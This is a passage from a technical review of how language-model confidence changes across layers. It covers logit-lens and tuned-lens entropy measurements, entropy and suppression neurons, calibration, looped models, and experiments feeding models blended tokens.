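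Settling and commitment can happen in either order. A token may lead for many layers before it holds most of the probability. A model could also commit before it settles, for example by putting 95% of the probability on "the" in layer 20 and 95% on "climate" in layer 25. Entropy would be about the same in both layers, even though the top token had changed.

Hu found that the entropy of the lens prediction first rose and then fell in the middle of the network, before the top-ranked token settled. In gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, Hu also found that the fall in entropy for individual tokens fit a common S-shaped curve fairly closely. On this evidence, entropy in these two models falls most sharply well before the last layers.

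Hu saved only the 256 most probable tokens at each layer and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, which can make entropy look much too low. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 and the other half is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. The true entropy is about 6.4 nats, but keeping only 256 tokens gives 0.03. Real distributions are less extreme, so the error will normally be smaller. Some of the fall in entropy in the middle layers may still come from the truncation, and with full distributions the fall might appear in later layers.

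### Equal progress in every layer

*A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (He and Su, 2024) reports that every layer improves the prediction by about the same factor. This seems to rule out a sudden change in the final layers.

At each layer, He and Su fitted a linear regression that estimates the next token from the hidden vector. The number it estimates is the token's index, meaning its position in the vocabulary list. They then calculated the share of variance that the regression fails to explain:

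PR = Σ (x − x̂)² / Σ (x − x̄)²

where x is the index of the token that came next, x̂ is the regression's estimate and x̄ is the average index. From one layer to the next, this share shrank by a roughly constant factor ρ:

PR(l) ≈ ρ^(l−1) · PR(1)

The logarithm of PR falls in a nearly straight line from layer to layer, with correlations between −0.983 and −0.997 across GPT, Llama, Mistral and several other models. Training produces this pattern, which was absent in Pythia-1B at the start and appeared after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps.

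The improvement can be very small. In GPT-1, ρ is about 0.993, so the unexplained share falls by only about 7% over the model's 12 layers. One reason may be that a token's index has little to do with its meaning. If the correct index is 5,000, an estimate of 5,001 counts as almost perfect even when the two tokens have nothing in common. A model could be certain of the next word while the regression fits badly, so PR cannot be used as a measure of entropy.

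Entropy could fall suddenly even if each layer added the same amount of evidence for the right token. For example, each layer of a 16-layer model might raise one token's logit by 1 relative to the logits of 100,000 other, equally likely tokens.

| Layers completed | Probability of the leading token | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 11.5 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 9.9 |
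| 12 | 0.62 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.2 |

The first eight layers lower entropy by about 0.2 nats and the last eight by about 11, although every layer changes the logits by an equal step. The difference arises because the softmax function turns equal steps in the logits into very unequal steps in probability. He and Su's law is therefore compatible with a late drop in entropy. The example also shows that a steep drop near the end does not prove that the last layers do anything special.

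### Errors of the logit lens

All the entropy measurements above depend on the logit lens, which doesn't work equally well for every model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the lens produced nothing sensible before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token was often the input token. After "The capital of France is", for example, the lens would return "is".

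Such errors can distort an entropy profile. In BLOOM, the lens often gave the input token a very high probability, which results in low entropy even though the model may not have computed anything about the next token. The low entropy at the start of the Llama profiles might have the same cause, since the first layer can barely use the context and so has no good basis for a confident prediction.

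Belrose and colleagues also measured a more general bias in the lens. They averaged the probability the lens gave each vocabulary token over a large amount of text, and compared this with the average in the final layer. The two averages would agree if the lens were unbiased. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them was 4 to 5 bits, or about 3 nats, at most layers. By comparison, the average output probabilities of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

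They identify two main causes. First, the logit lens leaves out whatever the remaining layers would have added, which can include a nearly constant vector that the model may depend on. Second, layers do not all store information in the same directions. The further apart two layers are, the less alike their vectors tend to be, and the final layer often differs sharply from those before it.

The tuned lens corrects for both. It has a matrix A(i) and a constant vector b(i) for each layer, and applies them before the model's own output step:

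p(i) = softmax(W · norm(A(i) x(i) + b(i)))

Training adjusts A(i) and b(i), but not the model itself, to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The corrected predictions had much less bias, and they usually approached the final distribution smoothly from layer to layer. To check that the tuned lens relies on information the model uses, Belrose and colleagues erased individual directions from the vectors at layer 18 of Pythia-410M. Directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

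The choice of lens also affects the measured settling depth. Belrose and colleagues expected examples that Pythia-12B learned late in training to settle in later layers. They found this to some degree on all eleven tasks they report when they used the tuned lens, but found the reverse on two of them with the logit lens. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens for their results on word types, but Hu measured settling depth with the logit lens, which makes those depths less certain.

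The tuned lens has its own drawback for measuring entropy. Suppose a vector in the middle of the network leads to 99% on "tea" in half of all cases and 99% on "coffee" in the other half, and nothing in the vector indicates which. The lens can do no better than predict the average, an even split with an entropy of 0.69 nats, although each final distribution has only 0.06. An average of distributions always has at least as much entropy as the distributions have on average, so a perfectly trained tuned lens would show at least as much average entropy at every earlier layer as at the last. A fall in entropy from the first layer to the last is therefore partly a product of the method, which also would not show an overconfident middle layer of the kind Lad and colleagues suspect in Pythia.

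### A late change of coordinates

The difference between layers matters most for claims about the final layers. If those layers convert information into a form the output matrix can read, the logit lens will show a sudden drop in entropy even if much earlier layers had already determined the prediction.

For example, suppose a model uses two-dimensional vectors and its vocabulary contains only "tea" and "coffee". The output matrix gives "tea" a logit equal to the vector's first coordinate and "coffee" the negative of that value. Before the last layer, the vector is (0, 3) when the model will answer "tea" and (0, −3) when it will answer "coffee". The first coordinate is zero in both cases, so the lens gives each token a probability of 0.5, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. The last layer rotates the vectors to (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which raises the probability of the model's answer to 0.998 and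 lowers the entropy to 0.02 nats.

The measured entropy drops sharply in one layer, but the model is no more certain than before, because the second coordinate already determined the answer. The layer also loses no information, since rotating the vectors back would recover the originals exactly. A tuned lens could learn the rotation and would show the same near-certainty at both layers.

Lad and colleagues found that swapping the last two layers of Pythia models produced predictions with very high entropy, while GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. If Pythia's last layer puts the vector into a form that only the output matrix can use, running another layer after it would cause this kind of damage. But the swap also gives both layers inputs they never received in training, which could be harmful in itself.

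If the entropy drop is much smaller with the tuned lens than with the logit lens, a change of coordinates explains much of it. If the drop is the same with both, a rotation or any other linear change is an unlikely cause. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used only the logit lens for their entropy profiles, and Belrose and colleagues did not include Qwen models in their tests, so it is still unknown how much of the drop in Qwen2-1.5B comes from a change of coordinates.

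### Normalisation and the choice of layers

The logit lens should apply the model's final rescaling, which brings vectors to a standard size, at every layer. Otherwise the length of the vector affects the entropy. For example, if one token's logit is 3 higher than the logits of 100,000 other tokens, which are all equal, the entropy is 11.5 nats. Making the vector five times longer without changing its direction raises the gap to 15 and lowers the entropy to 0.5 nats.

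Errors in rescaling could easily be mistaken for late commitment. Lad and colleagues found that the feed-forward networks make their largest contributions to the residual stream in the final layers, so vectors may become much longer there. If so, leaving out the rescaling would tend to sharpen the last readings. Rescaling only the last vector could create an artificial jump between the final two readings.

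Rizvi-Martel and colleagues leave the rescaling out of their formula for the lens, perhaps only as shorthand. Ali and colleagues also leave it out of their formula, but their sample code applies it.

Measuring entropy at only five layers adds to the uncertainty, because it makes the start of a fall hard to locate and can hide a late rise. For example, if entropy in a 28-layer model fell from 6 nats at layer 21 to 0.1 at layer 24, then rose to 0.6 by layer 27, measurements at only layers 21 and 27 would suggest a simple drop and miss a late rise like the one seen in some Pythia models.

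### The entropy of a layer's vectors

Other researchers use the word entropy for a property of the hidden vectors themselves. *Layer by Layer* (2025), by Skean, Arefin and colleagues, reports a measure called prompt entropy, which describes how widely the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt spread over different directions. To calculate it, one takes the inner product of every pair of vectors at a layer, arranges the results in a matrix, and scales the matrix so that its eigenvalues λ sum to one. The entropy is then

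S = −Σ λ log λ

If all the vectors in a ten-token prompt point in the same direction, the prompt entropy S is zero. If they have equal length and are all at right angles, S reaches its maximum of log 10, or 2.3 nats. The calculation doesn't use the vocabulary or the output matrix. Ten identical vectors could each decode to an even spread over 50,000 tokens, giving a prompt entropy of zero and a token entropy of 10.8 nats.

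Confusing prompt entropy with token entropy could reverse the conclusion. Skean and colleagues found a bottleneck in the middle layers of models that predict the next token, where prompt entropy is low. In Llama models, token entropy is high in many of the same layers, so the bottleneck is not evidence that a model commits to a token halfway through. The bottleneck also varies with architecture. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that measures like prompt entropy changed markedly in the middle layers of Pythia but stayed more stable in those of Mamba, which is not a transformer.

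The same work offers some indirect evidence about the last layer. In all three models tested, using hidden vectors from the best intermediate layer as input for other tasks gave an average accuracy at least 2% higher than using those from the final layer. The final vectors may be more specialised for predicting the next token, and so less useful for anything else. But a difference of this size would not mean that the other information has disappeared, and the tasks did not test whether the vectors still carried alternative candidates for the next token.

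## The neurons that sharpen and soften the final prediction

Entropy falls in the last layers of some models and rises in the last layers of others. To find out why, several groups looked for individual neurons that change a model's confidence. A neuron is one unit of a layer's feed-forward network. It computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream, and the layer adds the activation times a fixed output vector w back to the stream. Multiplying w by the output matrix W gives one value per vocabulary token, which shows how much the neuron directly raises or lowers that token's logit.

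### Prediction and suppression neurons

Lad and colleagues sorted the neurons of 11 models by two statistics of these values. Kurtosis is high when a few extreme values account for most of the variation. The sign of the skew shows whether those extremes lie mainly above or below the average. If a neuron raises the logits of 50 tokens by the same amount and leaves the other 49,950 unchanged, the kurtosis is about 1,000 and the skew about 32, compared with 3 and 0 for a bell curve. If it lowers the same 50 logits instead, the kurtosis stays the same and the skew becomes −32. Neurons with high kurtosis are prediction neurons if their skew is positive and suppression neurons if it is negative.

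Prediction neurons first appear around the middle of the network, peak at about 85% of its depth and then become rarer, so that suppression neurons outnumber them in the final layers. Microsoft's Phi models have the most of both, with nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer, several times the density in GPT-2 and Pythia.

Suppression neurons can sharpen or soften the output depending on which tokens they suppress, so a large number of them does not necessarily make it sharper. If a model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6, "coffee" 0.3 and "juice" 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 nats. Lowering the logits of "coffee" and "juice" by 0.5 reduces it to 0.76, while lowering the logit of "tea" by 0.5 raises it to 0.99. Lad and colleagues consider both effects possible and use the second to explain why entropy sometimes rises at the end of Pythia models.

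They also trained simple classifiers on the activations of 32 highly active neurons of these kinds to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than any that used one, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. The neurons that predicted best on their own were suppression neurons, so suppression neurons carry information about the next token as well as removing unwanted candidates.

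The skew test is ambiguous in newer models, which use gated neurons. In GPT-2, a strong activation is always positive, so the output vector alone determines which tokens the neuron promotes. A gated neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of one input vector and the output vector leaves such a neuron's behaviour unchanged. This also reverses the skew, so the same neuron could count as either a prediction or a suppression neuron.

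Gerstner and Schütze instead compared the direction that a neuron detects with the direction that it adds to the stream. The neuron strengthens the detected direction if the two are similar and removes it if they are opposite. For example, a "depletion" neuron, which removes what it detects, subtracts some of the "review" direction when the stream points towards "review" as the next word. In all 12 models they examined, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, the typical neuron tended to strengthen directions in early layers and remove them in the last ones. This fits the rise of suppression neurons in older models. It also doesn't show whether these neurons raise or lower entropy, because removing the leading candidate flattens the distribution, while removing its rivals sharpens it.

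### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues combined the neuron counts with their experiments on deleting and swapping layers. Changes to the first layer or the end of Pythia severely harmed predictions. After other changes, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and deeper models were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the exact order of these layers seems to matter little.

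They propose that models work in four overlapping stages:

1. Detokenization: the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest here.
2. Feature engineering: the following layers build up information about the context. The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, many prediction neurons jointly turn this information into candidates for the next token, and the lens prediction moves quickly towards the final one.
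4. Residual sharpening: the last layers remove features and candidates that the output no longer needs. Suppression neurons dominate.

The fourth stage is close to what Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Lad and colleagues counted suppression neurons in the last layers and measured entropy there, but did not switch the neurons off to see whether entropy changed. They also suspect that another mechanism takes over, because the models kept approaching their final distribution after prediction neurons had begun to decline. The stage's name, "residual sharpening", is therefore not proof that the last layers always lower entropy.

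### How entropy neurons flatten the distribution

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on late changes in confidence. It studies neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that have unusually large output vectors but almost no direct effect on the relative sizes of the logits. Training usually penalizes large weights, so these vectors should shrink if they have no effect. Because they stay large, they probably lower the loss in some other way.

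To find that other way, the researchers looked for input directions of the output matrix that have almost no influence on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions fit this description. Entropy neurons add their output almost entirely along these directions, which makes the vector longer without directly favouring any token. The final normalisation then scales the whole vector back to a standard size, which shrinks the part that determines the logits. This reduces the differences between the logits and flattens the distribution.

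A model with three-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show the effect. In this model, the logit of "coffee" is three times the first coordinate, the logit of "tea" is three times the second, and the third does not affect either logit. The final normalisation scales every vector to a length of 5. If the vector before normalisation is (3, 4, 0), it already has length 5, so the logits are 9 for "coffee" and 12 for "tea".

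Now an entropy neuron adds 12 to the third coordinate. The resulting vector, (3, 4, 12), has length 13, so the normalisation multiplies it by 5/13. The logits fall to 3.5 and 4.6.

| Added to the third coordinate | Length before normalisation | Gap between logits | Probability of "tea" | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 13.0 | 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

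"Tea" stays ahead in all three rows, and the balance between the first two coordinates doesn't change. The model therefore has the same information about "tea" and "coffee" in each row, although its output looks nearly certain in the first and fairly uncertain in the last.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing a neuron's activation at its average value and measuring the change in loss. They then repeated the test with the normalisation factor held constant. In the example above, the neuron would have no effect in the second test because the output matrix ignores the third coordinate. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two tests gave similar results. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller when the factor was held constant.

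The researchers found entropy neurons in all the model families they examined, but the change in normalisation accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, and only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. One cause of this difference may be dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values in the network to zero. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had a more pronounced set of ignored directions than an otherwise identical version trained without it. Entropy neurons may therefore depend partly on training choices unrelated to the next-token objective.

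### Why a model would learn to lower its confidence

In the example, adding 12 to the third coordinate raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.27 nats if "tea" comes next, and lowers it from 3.05 to 1.43 nats if "coffee" does. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss whenever "tea" follows less than about 88% of the time. Because the loss function penalizes overconfidence, training can favor keeping a neuron that makes the model less certain.

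Stolfo and colleagues observed this trade-off in one of GPT-2 Small's strongest entropy neurons. The neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented very high losses when the model was confidently wrong. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2-7B had the same effect.

The effect was largest in repeated text. The researchers immediately repeated passages of 100 tokens and measured GPT-2 Small's entropy during the second copy, where it was already low because the model could copy from the first. When they limited one entropy neuron's activation to its average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to a further 70%. In ordinary web text containing a repeated run of six tokens, limiting the same neuron lowered entropy by up to 20%. The 20% figure is a better guide to normal use, because exact repetition of a whole passage is an extreme case.

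The neuron seems to respond to repetition regardless of which token is repeated. Its activation during the second copy was about 9. It fell to about 4 when the researchers disabled an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current text, but only to about 8 when they replaced that head's output with its average during repetition. The average contains no information about which token to copy, but it apparently still indicates that the text is repeating, which is enough to produce most of the neuron's response.

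Limiting two other entropy neurons to their earlier averages slightly increased entropy, so their response to repetition had made the output a little sharper. The same mechanism can raise or lower entropy, because a weaker contribution along the ignored directions leaves the logits larger.

### What happens without the final normalisation

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced every normalisation step in GPT-2 with multiplication by a fixed number. They replaced the steps one at a time, fine-tuning the model in between to recover its performance. As expected, the neurons that had regulated confidence became inactive, because increasing the vector's length no longer reduced the scaling factor.

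The models still predicted text almost as well, with a loss on a filtered version of the Pile only 0.03 to 0.1 nats higher than that of the best comparison model. Entropy neurons are therefore not essential for a low average loss, although fine-tuning may have allowed other parts of the network to replace them.

Without the filter, the largest model's mean loss on the Pile rose to 130 nats, while the median stayed at 1.1. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to extreme overconfidence on a handful of sequences. The filter had removed passages with tokens that do not occur in the fine-tuning data, such as certain control characters. Normalisation limits the length of the final vector, and so how far apart the logits can get. Losing that limit could produce such errors even in a model that never had entropy neurons, so the high mean loss is not evidence of how important they are.

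### Token frequency neurons

In Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that less confident predictions were closer to the overall token frequencies in the training text. They also found neurons in the last layer, which they named token frequency neurons, that move the output towards or away from these frequencies.

Token frequency neurons change the logits directly, in proportion to the logarithm of each token's frequency. If "the" is 1,000 times as common as "teapot", adding 0.1 times the log frequency to each logit widens the gap between their logits by 0.69, which doubles the odds of "the" over "teapot". Unlike entropy neurons, they can therefore change which token ranks first.

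To identify these neurons, the researchers fixed each neuron's activation at its average while keeping the logits unchanged along the frequency direction. If holding that direction constant greatly reduced the neuron's effect on the loss, most of that effect had gone through token frequency. They found such neurons in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, however, entropy neurons influenced how close the output was to the overall token frequencies much more.

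When one token frequency neuron in Pythia-410M becomes more active, the output moves closer to the overall token frequencies and its entropy rises. Unexpectedly, the neuron does this by promoting rare tokens and suppressing common ones, so Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. In repeated passages, the same neuron's response to the repetition sharpened the prediction, since undoing that response raised entropy. A neuron can therefore sharpen or soften the output depending on the text.

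### Entropy neurons after post-training

GPT-2 and Pythia are base models, so their entropy neurons come from pretraining. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated whether post-training changes these neurons in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, since instruction-tuned models are often more overconfident than their base models. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output vectors and selected the ten with the smallest direct effect on the relative sizes of the logits.

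Between eight and ten of these neurons were the same before and after post-training in two versions of Llama-3.1-8B and two of Mistral-7B, and nine of ten matched in Llama-2-7B. The weight statistics of the matching neurons also barely changed. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. Post-training starts from the pretrained weights, so a large overlap is unsurprising. The comparison also covers only the neurons' output vectors. Their activations depend on earlier layers, and post-training changes those layers too. In the three-dimensional example, a neuron with the same output vector could add 12 before post-training and 5 afterwards, which would raise the probability of "tea" from 0.76 to 0.89. Ruling this out would require comparing both models' activations on the same text.

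### Confidence correction in the later layers

Confidence can also change before the last layer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the logit lens to models answering multiple-choice questions and compared accuracy with confidence at each layer. They measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. If a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70 right, the ECE is 0.2.

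In Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on humanities questions stayed near the chance level of 25% until about layer 22, then rose and levelled off at layer 26. The calibration error increased from layer 25 to layer 28 and then decreased through layer 31, while accuracy hardly changed. Joshi and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence that the later layers correct. They call this the confidence correction phase and report it in several models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

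By layer 28, Phi-2's answers are about as accurate as its final ones. The remaining layers mainly make its probabilities more realistic, which is the opposite of a final push towards certainty. But the logit lens can itself make a middle layer look overconfident, so checking this result with the tuned lens would be useful. Multiple-choice questions are also a narrow test, because the next token is nearly always one of a few letters.

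Joshi and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that correlates with changes in confidence. Shifting the vectors slightly along this direction reduced the calibration error without lowering accuracy. This experiment changes the model's actual output, so its result does not depend on the lens being accurate. It shows that confidence can vary separately from the choice of answer, but it does not show that the model uses this direction to correct its confidence.

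Last-layer neurons are only part of what determines a model's confidence, because attention heads can also affect it. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) describes a method that identifies attention heads linked to different patterns of confidence and correctness, then adjusts them. This improved calibration in several models while maintaining accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks.

### Brakes and the push towards one token

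Next-token pretraining produces neurons that lower confidence, and it maintains their large weights. This is hard to reconcile with a uniform push towards one token, which would make such neurons useless at best. It fits better with the average gradient, which pushes probabilities towards the frequencies in the text.

The suppression neurons studied by Lad and colleagues and the entropy neurons studied by Stolfo and colleagues show that late layers can both sharpen and soften the prediction. They don't show which effect is larger overall, so a model with these neurons can still be overconfident. Whether it is depends on the calibration of its final distribution.

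Entropy neurons also do not explain the late fall in entropy that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured in Qwen2-1.5B. None of these neuron experiments used blended tokens, so we don't know whether a blend activates the neurons that lower confidence. If it doesn't, that would be an interesting explanation, because the output could become very sharp while the hidden vector still contained the same balance of candidates. One could test this by recording the activations of entropy neurons for blended and ordinary inputs and then setting them to the same values.

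Most of the detailed evidence also comes from small or old models. Stolfo and colleagues studied entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The work on gated neurons covers newer models of up to 9 billion parameters, but it classifies neurons by their weights and does not measure their effect on entropy. The strongest current models may regulate their confidence in other ways.

Even in small models, entropy neurons may do more than adjust confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that when a prompt contradicts something the model learned in training, disabling entropy neurons can change whether the model uses the prompt or its training. Rescaling all logits equally could not change the top-ranked answer, so such a switch must come from another effect of these neurons or from small changes that add up over several generated tokens.

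### Models that repeat their layers

Looped models run the same block of layers several times before producing a token, so they can help show whether the neurons that shape the final prediction belong to every round of computation or only to the last step. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) counted prediction and suppression neurons in several looped models.

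In most of these models, some layers run only once, after the final repetition. Prediction and suppression neurons were mostly in these layers, so the repeated block can keep updating the hidden vector without turning it into a specific next-token prediction on each repetition.

Ouro, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, has 24 layers in a single block that it normally runs four times. It has no closing layers, so the prediction and suppression neurons are inside that block. This matches the multiple-choice accuracy measured with the lens, which in later rounds fell in the early layers and recovered towards the end of the block. Blayney and colleagues interpret this fall and recovery as the model converting its vector out of the form used for next-token prediction and then back into it.

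Ouro's training may also encourage this, because its loss includes predictions from every round, whereas the other models need a good prediction only after their final layers. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the objective. The division into prediction and suppression neurons is also unreliable for models with gated neurons, such as the one built from Llama. Still, the location of neurons with strong effects on a few tokens suggests that this kind of processing is concentrated just before the model has to predict a token. In Ouro, the next round can then turn the vector back into a form suited to further processing.

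## Trained networks compared with untrained ones

Entropy profiles and neuron studies describe trained models, so they cannot show how much of the sharpening comes from training. Rizvi-Martel et al. and Backour each tried to find out by giving the same blended inputs to trained networks and to copies with random weights.

### Equal blends of random tokens

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared the trained Pythia-1B with a copy that had random weights, giving the networks equal blends of k random tokens. For every k, entropy dropped rapidly in the trained network's final layers but stayed near the maximum throughout the untrained copy. The maximum is ln 50,254, or about 10.8 nats, because the Pythia tokeniser has 50,254 tokens, according to *Hidden Holes* (2024).

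The researchers then repeated the measurement on checkpoints, copies of the model that its developers saved during pretraining. At the first checkpoints, the entropy of the final distribution was near its maximum. It decreased gradually as the model was trained on more text, again for every k.

The checkpoints are the stronger part of the experiment. Pythia-1B is a base model, so instruction tuning and reinforcement learning cannot have caused the fall. Logit lens errors cannot have caused it either, because at the last layer the lens returns the model's actual prediction. But measuring only the last layer does not show where in the network the sharpening happens, or whether the location changes during training.

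The steep drop is also somewhat surprising for Pythia models. Lad and colleagues found that entropy in these models sometimes rises in the final layers on ordinary text. Blends of random tokens may therefore produce a drop that ordinary text does not.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Qwen2-1.5B and QwQ-32B blends of tokens that made sense in context. Each blend combined, with equal weights, the 3, 10 or 15 tokens that the model ranked highest while solving a mathematics problem. By the middle layers, the lens prediction was nearly the same as when the model received only its top-ranked token. The equal weights did not favour that token. The network may have recovered it from the preceding text, or the choice among these tokens may have made little difference to what came next. Replacing the blend with the second-ranked token would help to distinguish these explanations.

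### Why entropy falls for any input

The random-weight copy of Pythia-1B has high entropy because it has learned nothing. Its logits are small random numbers, so every token gets nearly the same probability. If the logits follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the entropy over a vocabulary of V tokens is approximately

H ≈ ln V − s²/2

With s = 1, Pythia-1B's output entropy would start at about 10.3 nats, whether its input was a blend, a single word or a whole paragraph. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) reports a similar starting point for a small OPT model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, whose entropy at the first checkpoint was 98.3% of the maximum of 9.01 nats.

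Any useful training lowers this number. One of the first things a language model learns is how common each token is. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) describes models that, after 100 training steps, produced "the", a comma or a full stop 99.8% of the time. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that Pythia models began training without a single direction in their hidden vectors that encodes token frequencies, and acquired one within a few thousand steps.

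We can estimate how much learning overall token frequencies lowers entropy. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word is about a tenth as common as the first. If Pythia's tokens followed this law exactly, a model that always predicted their overall frequencies would have an entropy of about 7.6 nats. Entropy would have fallen by more than 3 nats for every input, even though the model would not yet be using its input.

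Next, models learn which tokens tend to follow which. In the same study of learning curves, 86.5% of the completions after 1,000 training steps contained the phrase "of the first". *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) isolated a small set of Pythia-1B's parameters that predicts the next token from the current one alone. The match between these predictions and the frequencies of token pairs peaked more than a thousand steps after the full model had begun to go beyond those frequencies.

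On real text, theory even predicts how far entropy should fall. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that when training has converged, a model's average entropy equals its average loss on the training data. To see why, suppose we multiply the output matrix by a number s, which multiplies every logit by s. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is

Σ p(v) z(v) − z(g)

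where g is the token that came next. After training has converged, this slope must be zero on average, because otherwise a slightly larger or smaller s would lower the loss. The loss and the entropy can be written as

L = log Σ exp(z(u)) − z(g)

H = log Σ exp(z(u)) − Σ p(v) z(v)

The difference between the loss L and the entropy H equals the slope above, so it is also zero on average. If training lowers the loss from 10.8 to 2.5 nats, average entropy must also fall to 2.5 nats.

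Developers usually stop pretraining before it has fully converged, but Zucchet and Linderman found that the two numbers matched closely in OLMo 2 models of several sizes and in Pythia models. Falling entropy on real text therefore does not by itself indicate overconfidence. The equality holds only on average, so a model could still be too certain in some contexts and too uncertain in others. It also can't be assumed to hold for blends, because they are not part of the training data.

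### The entropy of a faithful blend

A fairer test compares the trained network with itself. Suppose we give it each of the k tokens separately and call the resulting predictions p(1) to p(k). If the model handled the blend perfectly, in the sense of keeping every candidate at its original weight, its output would be the average of these predictions:

p̄ = (p(1) + … + p(k)) / k

Viswanathan and Park (2025), in *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion*, give the identity we need, which has the same form as the entropy-plus-KL split of the loss:

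H(p̄) = mean of H(p(i)) + mean of KL(p(i)‖p̄)

The second term cannot be negative, so the entropy of the average prediction is at least the mean entropy of the separate predictions. The second term also cannot exceed ln k, because the average gives every token at least 1/k of the probability that p(i) gives it, which keeps the ratio p(i)/p̄ at or below k. This limit is 0.69 nats for two tokens and 2.3 nats for ten. The term reaches the limit when the separate predictions have no tokens in common.

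For a blend of ten tokens, the benchmark looks like this. The last two rows use invented values for the separate predictions.

| State of the network | Mean entropy of the ten separate predictions | Entropy of a faithful blend |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Knows only token frequencies | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Moderately certain after each token | 4.0 | 4.0 to 6.3 |
| Nearly certain after each token | 0.5 | 0.5 to 2.8 |

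Entropy can therefore fall far below 10.8 nats even when the model keeps all ten candidates. Random draws from a vocabulary include many word fragments, some of which have only one sensible completion. If all ten candidates are such fragments and their completions differ, a faithful model gives each completion a probability of 0.1. The entropy of its prediction is then 2.3 nats, 8.5 below the starting value.

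Now suppose the model ignores nine of the ten tokens and predicts from one chosen at random. On average, its entropy equals the mean entropy of the separate predictions. Ignoring the other nine explains at most 2.3 nats of the fall, and any further fall down to that mean reflects what the model has learned about single tokens. Entropy on blends below this mean would be good evidence of excess sharpening, because the model would be more certain when given a blend than it is, on average, when given the tokens separately.

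Rizvi-Martel and colleagues do not compare the blend with the average of the separate predictions, so their result shows that training lowers entropy on blends, but not that it removes candidates.

Their use of several values of k is a partial substitute. A model that kept all the candidates would tend to have higher entropy for larger k, but a model that followed just one would have about the same entropy for every k. They report that entropy collapses regardless of k, which fits a model that follows one candidate if the final values are also similar. However, a model that kept all the candidates would show the same pattern if most random tokens led to similar predictions, such as a comma.

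Matching entropies would not settle the question either, since two distributions can have the same entropy and share no tokens. A better measure is the KL divergence between the model's prediction for the blend and p̄, which is zero for a faithful blend. If the separate predictions for ten blended tokens have no tokens in common, a model that follows only one of the ten has a divergence of 2.3 nats.

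Shen, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Superposed Decoding*, made a related comparison in the base version of Llama-2-7B. Their method writes several drafts of a text at once by feeding the model a blend of the latest token from each draft. To test this, they ran the model on a blend of three likely continuations of a passage and compared the resulting vector with the weighted average of the vectors from running each continuation separately. The mean cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.6 for the first ten steps, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

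A complete collapse could produce a similar result, although this one suggests partial preservation. If the three separate vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, each has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with their unweighted average. Shen and colleagues weighted the drafts by probability, which would usually make the similarity between the leading draft and the average higher.

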